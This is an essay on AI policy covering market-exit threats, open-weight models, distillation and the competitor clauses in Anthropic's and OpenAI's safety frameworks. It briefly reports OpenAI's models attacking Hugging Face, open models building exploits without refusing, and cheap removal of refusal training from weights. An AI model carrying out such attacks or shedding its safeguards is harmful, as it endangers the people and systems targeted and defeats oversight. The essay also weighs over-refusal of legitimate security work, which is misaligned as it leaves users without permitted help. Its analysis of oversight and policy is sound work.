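In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company could "cease operating" there (Perrigo, 2023). His fuller statement, quoted in ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*, was conditional: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He added that there were technical limits to what was possible. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, 2023).

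Altman was talking about ending sales in the EU, which was the only way OpenAI could have avoided the AI Act. The Act covers providers wherever they are based if their systems affect the EU market, so relocating an office would not have helped. OpenAI would have had to give up the whole EU market, which, in The Decoder's (2023) view, it had never planned to leave to Google. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said lawmakers would not let American companies blackmail them.

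OpenAI stayed. Two years later, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told California's governor in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025) that the company intended to sign the EU's code of practice, which developers can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. This doesn't prove that Altman was bluffing, because the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 differed from the draft he had criticized. He had told Reuters that the draft "would be overregulating" and that he had heard the EU would pull it back. He may also have meant only what he said, that a company has to stop if it can't comply with a law.

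Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta both decided not to release their latest AI models in Europe, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. This is the best evidence in any of these episodes that rules can deprive a market of products. But it is evidence of withdrawal, not relocation, since both companies kept developing the products for customers elsewhere. Apple later brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in the spring of 2025, so those customers got them some months late.

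A company can also time a release to put pressure on a government, and Lancieri and colleagues treat these decisions partly as threats that accompany lobbying. To tell such pressure from real difficulty in complying, officials can check whether the company later released the product without a change in the law, and whether rivals with similar products complied from the start.

Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025 but stayed in the EU market, so in Hirschman's terms it used voice rather than exit. It said that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show that it complies in some other way, so the law continued to apply to Meta.

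### Warnings about California

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required safeguards against using AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. OpenAI (2024) warned in a letter to Wiener that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. OpenAI also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

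These warnings describe three different moves: incorporating elsewhere, relocating staff, and withholding models from California. Wiener called the idea of companies fleeing a "tired argument" and replied that the bill would still apply to any business offering its services to Californians, as Fortune (2024) reported. He was right about the first two moves, since neither would have exempted a company that kept its Californian customers. Withholding models would have avoided the bill, but only if the company gave up those customers. Wiener's reply did not address the engineers and entrepreneurs who might start their next company in another state.

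OpenAI's letter also contained evidence that moving would be expensive. OpenAI noted that many of the industry's leading developers and researchers live and work in California, so a company that left would have to persuade its staff to move too or recruit where there were fewer such people. OpenAI did not name a state that companies would move to. It asked instead for federal rules, which would have applied in every state. Moving to Texas would not have given it the federal regulator it said it preferred.

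Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office), so nobody learned whether companies would have left. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to pressure from technology companies, which appealed to the race to innovate. If that is right, the companies got what they wanted without having to show they would leave.

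OpenAI took a similar line on SB 53 the following year, when Lehane urged California to protect smaller developers from "a liability regime that pushes them out of California". He also proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, even though OpenAI's chief executive had once talked of leaving Europe. OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party in a year, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 and limited the bill to the largest companies before it passed.

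Newsom signed the weaker law, SB 53 without audits, in September 2025, and OpenAI stayed in California. We can't infer much from that about whether it would have stayed under SB 1047, or under SB 53 with audits.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. Constantin notes that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had not triggered any of the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for such behaviour during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. In September it backed four Californian AI bills and called for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

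The stricter rule may still be a substantial burden. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI was already paying for these safeguards, and a stricter law would make its rivals pay for them too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers, but also that the protections might be necessary. The proposal would keep out small companies only if California extended the requirements to them, since SB 53's main duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

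A developer's gain from staying changes over time. It may resist a precaution when it would be the only one paying for it, then ask for the same precaution after an accident has forced it to pay. Officials who treat a threat to leave as permanent may keep a rule too weak for years after the threat is no longer credible.

### When users leave and the company stays

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. In the game's terms, OpenAI chose to comply. It responded to the concerns, and the authority lifted the block in late April. Many ChatGPT users looked for a way around the block while it was in place.

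Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, measured the effect of Italy's ChatGPT block using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compared the four working days from March 27 with the four from April 3. If output changed only in Italy, the block was the likely cause. They found no significant change in the overall quantity or quality of Italian output, although users closed fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the block, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

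Kreitmeir and Raschky studied evasion of Italy's block by using daily data from across the EU to estimate what would have happened without it. On the first working day, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52.2 points higher than expected on an index from 0 to 100. Over the whole week, they averaged 20.6 points higher. Use of Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, barely changed through its ordinary entry points but rose by about 9.4 percent through its unlisted ones, which are harder to block.

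These figures show that people tried to get around the block, but not how many succeeded. People who search for a VPN don't always subscribe to one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. Many employers also forbid VPNs on their networks. The evidence on productivity is less settled. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered about 8,000 users and found that Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50 percent less likely to publish a software release in the first two working days of the block. The 2024 paper, which replaces it, uses a larger sample and different measures of output. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7 percent just after the block began. It also finds that searches for VPNs rose during the block and returned to normal when it ended.

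If a developer carried out a threat to leave a market, some of its customers there would probably keep using its product through a VPN. Local sales figures therefore overstate what the developer would lose by leaving. They also understate what the government would lose, because its rule would no longer cover the product those customers were using. The Italian block may understate this problem, because programmers could still legally use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. More of them might have got around the block if every such tool had disappeared at once.

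### Do strict rules drive development away?

The best argument that strict rules drive developers away is that they can do so without anyone announcing it. A developer seldom closes a laboratory because of a new law, but it may build the next one somewhere else, and its founders may never consider the stricter place at all. Public threats provide no evidence about these choices. Governments also tend to soften or abandon the proposals that provoke the loudest warnings, so the rules most likely to cause departures are the least likely to take effect. We would therefore expect few departures if the threats were empty, but also if they were real and governments gave way in time.

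Competition between countries strengthens the argument, because a rule could do damage even if no company moved. US vice-president JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their American rivals. If the lead in AI is narrow and valuable, the harm from even a small delay could outweigh a rule's benefits.

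In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security questions but argues that deregulation doesn't answer them and that the lead it is supposed to protect doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards for speed gets only a brief advantage. This weakens the case for sacrificing safety to stay ahead. But catching up this quickly also means that a developer beyond a rule's reach could soon match those bound by it, which is a problem for any rule against weakest-link harm.

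Abiri also disputes that regulation slows companies down. He writes that companies find well-designed oversight makes development smoother, that unclear liability holds them back, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He adds that environmental standards helped to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The point about investment is weak, because rich countries attract investment and also tend to regulate, so regulation may not be what attracts the investment. The comparison with cars is also flawed, because a government can stop a car at the border far more easily than a digital service. His point about uncertainty fits the episodes better. Apple and Meta complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and OpenAI asked for "clarity and certainty" in its letter against SB 1047. Companies have an obvious reason to complain about uncertainty rather than admit that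 they dislike the cost, but a government can easily test the complaint by making the rule clearer without making it weaker.

His last argument is that deregulation makes countries less secure because it lets dangerous capabilities spread to everyone, including their adversaries. That is a reason to want rules even if they drive some developers away, but it doesn't show that developers will stay.

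The episodes are evidence that companies will hold back or delay products in a market whose rules they dislike, and that warnings of departure influence legislators. No frontier developer in these episodes moved its headquarters or laboratories to escape an AI safety rule. The episodes don't show whether such rules affect where developers put new laboratories. That would require counts of investment before and after a rule, like those economists have collected for banking and other industries. For now, officials should treat a threat to delay a product or train the next model abroad as plausible. They should not make concessions when a company threatens to move its headquarters over a rule that would still apply after the move.

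## How to account for open-weight models

A user can switch to an open-weight model without the building, workforce and willing host government that a developer needs to move abroad. The Italian programmers who used a VPN to get around the ChatGPT block were still OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI could refuse their requests or close their accounts. Nobody has that control over a programmer who runs an open model on a private server.

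A model may refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. This is often easy, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran an investigation with the House's China committee, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. Some models comply even without this step. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to build exploits, which are programs that attack a flaw in other software. The model never refused in ten such tasks, according to the center's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

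Mistakes are also harder to correct. A state that has driven a laboratory abroad can amend its rule and perhaps win the laboratory back, but if officials discover that a published model is dangerous, they can only prepare for its misuse.

### Users who switch and developers who publish

Developers can also publish a model's weights to escape duties that apply to hosted services, such as watching for misuse and banning abusers.

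Suppose a developer earns $30 million a year by hosting its model, and would earn $10 million from support contracts if it published the weights instead. Hosting earns it $20 million more, so a monitoring duty that costs $25 million would lead it to publish. The rule would then have made a badly monitored model impossible to monitor. To prevent this, legislators can base duties on what a model can do and count publishing it as supplying it, as the Illinois Act does for large companies. Developers could avoid the White House's voluntary reviews by publishing their weights. The reviews examine certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but reportedly don't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

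The large open releases of 2026 have explanations other than avoiding legal duties. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes China's to a state-backed strategy of making other countries depend on Chinese models and charging for them later. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, though no rule seems to have required the delay (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It let selected security firms test the model and then published it under a licence that permits almost any use (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). An official who suspects a developer of publishing to avoid a duty could check whether it published similar models before the duty existed.

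Users who switch to open-weight models are the larger problem for a rule on closed models, because they can switch even if every closed developer stays and complies. How much of the rule's effect they undo depends on how good the open models are, what they cost to run and how many people use them.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models are behind closed ones in months. They find the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open model, then count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method and puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind, because it scored 51 on an index of general ability and GPT-5.4 had reached that score in March. But the best closed model available in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. When closed models are improving quickly, an open model can therefore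 be only a few months behind and still be much less capable.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap from January to May instead of relying on one release, which is sensible because scores for single models are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, a leading open model released in April, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of about 148 to 159. That range includes the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, one of the best closed models at the time.

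CAISI also combines tests, giving more weight to a model's success on hard tasks than on easy ones. It runs open models on its own servers. AISI looks only at cyberattacks. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts to break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
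| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best since January | Overall | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. A developer can train on a public test, deliberately or not, which makes its model look better than it is. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI's results show the same pattern. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. On a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, they scored 42 and 61 percent.

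A single model can also lead at one task and lag far behind at another. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best American models at designing web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that the gap had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". A week after the release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it far behind the best closed models at hacking. Someone designing rules to prevent cyberattacks should use the lag in hacking ability, and someone worried about biological weapons would need a separate measurement.

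### Cost and share of use

Open models are usually cheaper than closed ones. At list prices, one of AISI's longest attempts on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that costs less per attempt may need more attempts, so AISI also compared tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The saving is smaller for the best open models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce gives an average of $0.95 per task for Kimi K3 and $1.06 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

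These prices are for models hosted by a company, which can refuse requests and keep records. Someone who wants no supervision must rent or buy hardware to run the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips rather than a home computer. The expense matters little to a criminal group that expects to steal millions, but it may deter a curious teenager.

Share of use is the hardest to measure. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies widely use Chinese open models, and it questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about them. It also found that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. Download counts leave out those copies and include files that nobody ran.

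Even a perfect count of open-model users would not show how many switched because a closed model refused them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that many users choose open models because they are good enough. Researchers could isolate the effect of a safeguard by comparing traffic at companies that host open models just before and after a closed developer tightens its refusals, much as Kreitmeir and Raschky did with VPN searches in Italy. This comparison would still miss people who run models privately.

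### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This costs far less than working out from scratch how to produce such answers, and developers often use it to make small versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a rival's model without permission.

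In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The House Homeland Security Committee writes that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from, and that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken this way. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). None of these claims is a measurement, and all of the sources may have reasons to favour their own account.

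If American developers stopped distillation and the lag of Chinese models then grew, that would be better evidence of distillation's effect. The lag may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. But Ahmed attributes this to export controls on chips as well as the crackdown on distillation, so a longer lag would not show how much each contributed.

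Distillation gives closed developers some influence over the lag. A model trained on another's answers learns little from refusals, so safeguards on closed models may also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. If so, a duty to detect and block mass copying would protect the public as well as the developer's business, though it would do little to stop a company from training its model for hacking directly.

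### What a safeguard still achieves

Suppose 100 people each make a harmful request to a closed model, and a safeguard stops 90 of them. Half of those 90 give up. The other 45 turn to an open model that gives them 80 percent as much help, so they do as much harm as 36 successful requests to the closed model would. Adding the 10 requests that the safeguard missed makes 46, so the safeguard has reduced harm by 54 percent instead of 90.

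If b is the share of requests that the safeguard stops, d the share of stopped users who switch, and q the help an open model gives compared with the closed one, the net reduction is

b × (1 − d × q) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 54%

Leakage is d × q, or 40 percent. As the lag shrinks, q rises towards 1, and more people may also switch because the open model becomes worth the trouble.

| Help from the open model | Half switch | 80% switch | All switch |
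|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72% | 61% | 54% |
| 80% | 54% | 32% | 18% |
| 90% | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 100% | 45% | 18% | 0% |

If half the users don't bother to switch, even an equally good open model cancels only half the safeguard's benefit. In the original example, a safeguard that stopped 99 percent of requests instead of 90 would raise the net reduction only from 54 to 59 percent. Persuading a fifth of the switchers to give up, with the safeguard still stopping 90 percent, would raise it to 61 percent.

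The hardest number to choose is q, the relative help. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, or 60 percent as much help by that measure. But it finished the attack only once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the two best closed models, which suggests about 15 percent. On another test, the best closed models gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. If half the users switch, these three measures give a net reduction of 63, 83 or 90 percent. A designer should measure whether the open model can complete the harmful task, because a partial attack doesn't help an attacker who needs a finished one. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are.

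This also explains why a safeguard can delay harm. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous skill and no open model can match it for six months. The safeguard reduces harm by 90 percent during those months, because users would gain nothing by switching. If an open model then catches up and half the users switch, the reduction falls to 45 percent, for an average of 67.5 percent over the first year. The average would be 60 percent with a four-month lag and about 49 percent with a one-month lag. Even if everyone switched as soon as an open model caught up, the safeguard would have prevented most of the harm for six months.

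AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits at a comparable level. That gave defenders about five months to use the strongest models to find and fix flaws. The next lag may be shorter or longer, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

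The months help only if defenders use them to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. Software makers could use the preparation time to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and sending it to users. It is already too late for banks in South Korea to prepare for this generation of models. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of the largest banks with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committee cites.

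### The dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026 Washington was weighing a ban on Chinese AI models. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), which opposed "premature restrictions" on open weights. Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, reported that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta had released its Muse Spark model in April without publishing the weights.

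OpenAI signed the letter after publication, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by August 2. The longer list, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also includes Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

Anthropic signed neither version of the letter, but that doesn't amount to support for a ban. It may have disliked the letter's defense of distillation as a common and legitimate technique, since the White House had accused China of copying its models. But OpenAI signed, even though Reuters reports that its terms also restrict using its models to build competitors.

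The signatories accept that nobody can control weights after release. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find faults in open models more easily, and that closed models can also be stolen or misused. They also warn that restrictions could drive innovation overseas, which is a threat that a whole industry could leave. The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and DoorDash, which signed the longer version, was one of the companies the House committees had questioned about using Chinese models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) asked whether the companies' support was genuine.

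Critics of open release think the defensive argument is overstated. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it, but Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its defenses in a week, which is enough time for a ransomware gang to change its methods. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art, less than a month after his company signed the letter.

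The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks after years of warnings. A ban would stop companies that obey the law, such as Airbnb, from using Chinese models and American hosting companies from offering them, but a criminal who had already downloaded the weights would still have them. A ban might therefore greatly reduce the country's commercial dependence on China while hardly changing d, the share of harmful users who switch. The committee also recommends building a competitive American alternative and finding out which models companies are running.

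### Whether to regulate closed models alone

The best argument for holding closed models to a stricter standard than open ones is that new dangers usually appear in closed models first. In AISI's tests since 2023, the most capable models have consistently been closed. Without safeguards on these models, attackers would get each new capability immediately instead of months later, through a service that requires no hardware or expertise. Many people who ask for harmful help are impulsive or unskilled, and won't set up a server to run an open model after a refusal. If each person's misuse adds to the total harm, stopping these people is worthwhile whatever others do.

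However, the benefit of restricting a closed model shrinks as open models improve, while the burden on honest users does not. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting a closed model has little point once freely available ones can do nearly the same. Safeguards also refuse some legitimate requests, such as those from a security researcher testing a client's network. If that researcher moves to an open model, the closed developer loses a customer and the chance to notice if the account is later misused. And if the harm is weakest-link, one capable open model can be enough to cancel the benefit.

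A safeguard on a closed model prevents less harm when users switch to an open model with the same skill. Suppose that for every 100 harmful requests, the safeguard's wrong refusals do as much damage as 20 successful harmful requests. While no open model has the skill that the safeguard restricts, it prevents 90 of the 100 and is clearly worth having. If an equally good open model appears and half the users switch, the safeguard prevents 45 and is still worth having. If 80 percent switch, it prevents only 18 and does more harm than good. A standard for closed models should therefore be strictest for the skills that no open model yet has. Once an open model acquires one of those skills, officials need an estimate of how many people switch before they can decide whether to relax the standard for that skill.

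## How to write commitments when rival suppliers may not follow

Some customers who dislike a developer's safeguards switch to another company's closed model instead of an open one. A developer that slows down to make its models safer may also lose staff and its technical lead to a rival that doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have written competitor clauses into their safety policies because of this risk.

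Whether such a clause helps depends on what a developer could gain by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose two developers each choose either to race or to hold back, for example by delaying a model until it is safer. The table shows one developer's payoff.

| Its choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, first game | 2 | 1 |
| Race, second game | 4 | 1 |

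If the rival restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average. In the first game, a stag hunt, racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so a developer does at least as well by restraining when p is one half or more. In the second game, a prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. That is always 1 more than restraint, so a developer that plays once never restrains unless someone outside the game forces it to.

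### What a conditional promise can fix

In the first game, developers race because they don't trust each other. A developer that is 40 percent sure its rival will hold back will race, but if a promise makes it 60 percent sure, it will hold back too. The promise needs no penalty, because a developer that expects its rival to hold back has nothing to gain by racing.

Wording still matters because two developers who each promise to hold back only after the other does can both race forever without breaking their word. One of them has to go first, or both have to start on the same date. Having more rivals also makes restraint harder. If a developer benefits from holding back only when all five of its rivals do the same, and they decide independently, each rival must be about 87 percent likely to hold back for restraint to make sense.

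In the second game, suppose a developer promises to restrain if its rival does. If the rival believed this, it would have a good reason to restrain, since racing would bring it 1 instead of 3. But once the rival has restrained, the developer can get 4 by breaking its promise. The rival can foresee this, so it has no reason to rely on the promise. A fine of more than 1 on anyone who races would make restraint the better choice, because racing always brings exactly 1 more than restraint.

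Two developers that face the same choice every month can also punish each other. Suppose each values next month's payoff at 80 percent of this month's. A developer that secretly breaks its promise gains 1 a month until its rival notices and starts racing too, and then loses 2 a month. Breaking the promise doesn't pay if the rival notices within four months. If that figure is 60 percent instead of 80, the rival has to notice within two months. Outside inspectors who work quickly could therefore make a promise believable without fining anyone.

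This fails if racing could win a lead that nobody can overcome, because the others could not punish the winner in a later round. Developers may therefore be playing the first game when a precaution is minor and the second when it means stopping for months. The reward for racing alone may also grow once AI systems speed up AI research, since a small lead could then widen by itself. If so, conditional promises are most useful before that point.

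### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic used to describe its safety policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. But Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy also contained an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

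Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, in effect from July 8, keeps this split.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams aren't significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
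| Models that replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, which probably requires security against theft by states |
| Models that automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Log and check all critical development work, research stronger security, test models' behaviour and publish the findings for outside review | Make a strong argument that hostile states, the company's own staff and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

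Anthropic expects to meet both standards for the first danger. For the third, it says it can't guarantee by itself that such advanced AI will be safe.

An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic commits to doing more. The first two involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, unless it stops believing that its lead is significant.
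- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then match or exceed their precautions and delay its own work until it does.
- **A competitor has a better precaution.** The precaution would reduce risk significantly, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay anything.

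The appendix contains no firm commitment that applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. A single careless rival cancels the second commitment, even if every other developer is careful.

If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models are already dangerous, it must publish a comparison of its precautions with those of its competitors. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the decision.

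### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to reduce its safeguards against a particular danger if another frontier developer has developed or released a model with that dangerous capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

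The condition about overall risk is strict for additive harm, because every model with weaker safeguards adds to the total, but it is much looser for weakest-link harm. If anyone can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, OpenAI could plausibly argue that weakening its own safeguards would change little. Almost any safeguard would then also meet the requirement to stay more protective than the rival.

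The summary in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions only rivals that release a dangerous model, but the framework itself also covers rivals that develop one. Outsiders can test a released model but usually can't see one in development, so a clause that applies only after a rival releases a model is easier to check.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Its own company plan | Full safeguards |
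| Possible change | Up, if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful | Down, if a rival is careless |
| If the evidence is unclear | The lower standard stays | The higher standard stays |
| Minimum | The company plan | More protective than the careless rival |

Both companies demand good evidence before they change anything, which makes OpenAI slower to weaken its safeguards and Anthropic slower to strengthen its own. Suppose a rival is careless in one case out of five, and a company judges this correctly 80 percent of the time. Half of its findings of carelessness will then be wrong. At 95 percent accuracy, about one in six will be wrong. So a company that lowers its safeguards on weak evidence will often be reacting to a rival that was careful.

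OpenAI's 2025 clause may not last, though designers can still learn from its wording. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company said it was rewriting the framework after its models attacked Hugging Face and it found that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. It had not settled what would happen to the conditions for responding to a careless rival.

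### What the companies did when they reached their thresholds

OpenAI reached its threshold first. Under its 2025 framework, if a model has critical hacking ability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and stopped a significant number of research projects involving Astra. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it also introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent to its computing needs. A rival with the same number of chips and no such monitoring could do about a fifth more work.

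OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards at considerable cost, even though the competitor clause might have let it argue for weaker ones. This is some evidence that a firm commitment to halt can work. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing incident, it halted only part of its work, and it wrote the standards for ending the halt.

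By July, Anthropic had defined its threshold as an observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress. The doubling had to be plausibly due to AI doing much of the research, and it had to look likely to lead to further acceleration. If models had been improving ninefold a year by some measure, doubling the rate would mean improving 81-fold a year, because each year would contain two years' worth of progress. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current ones do.

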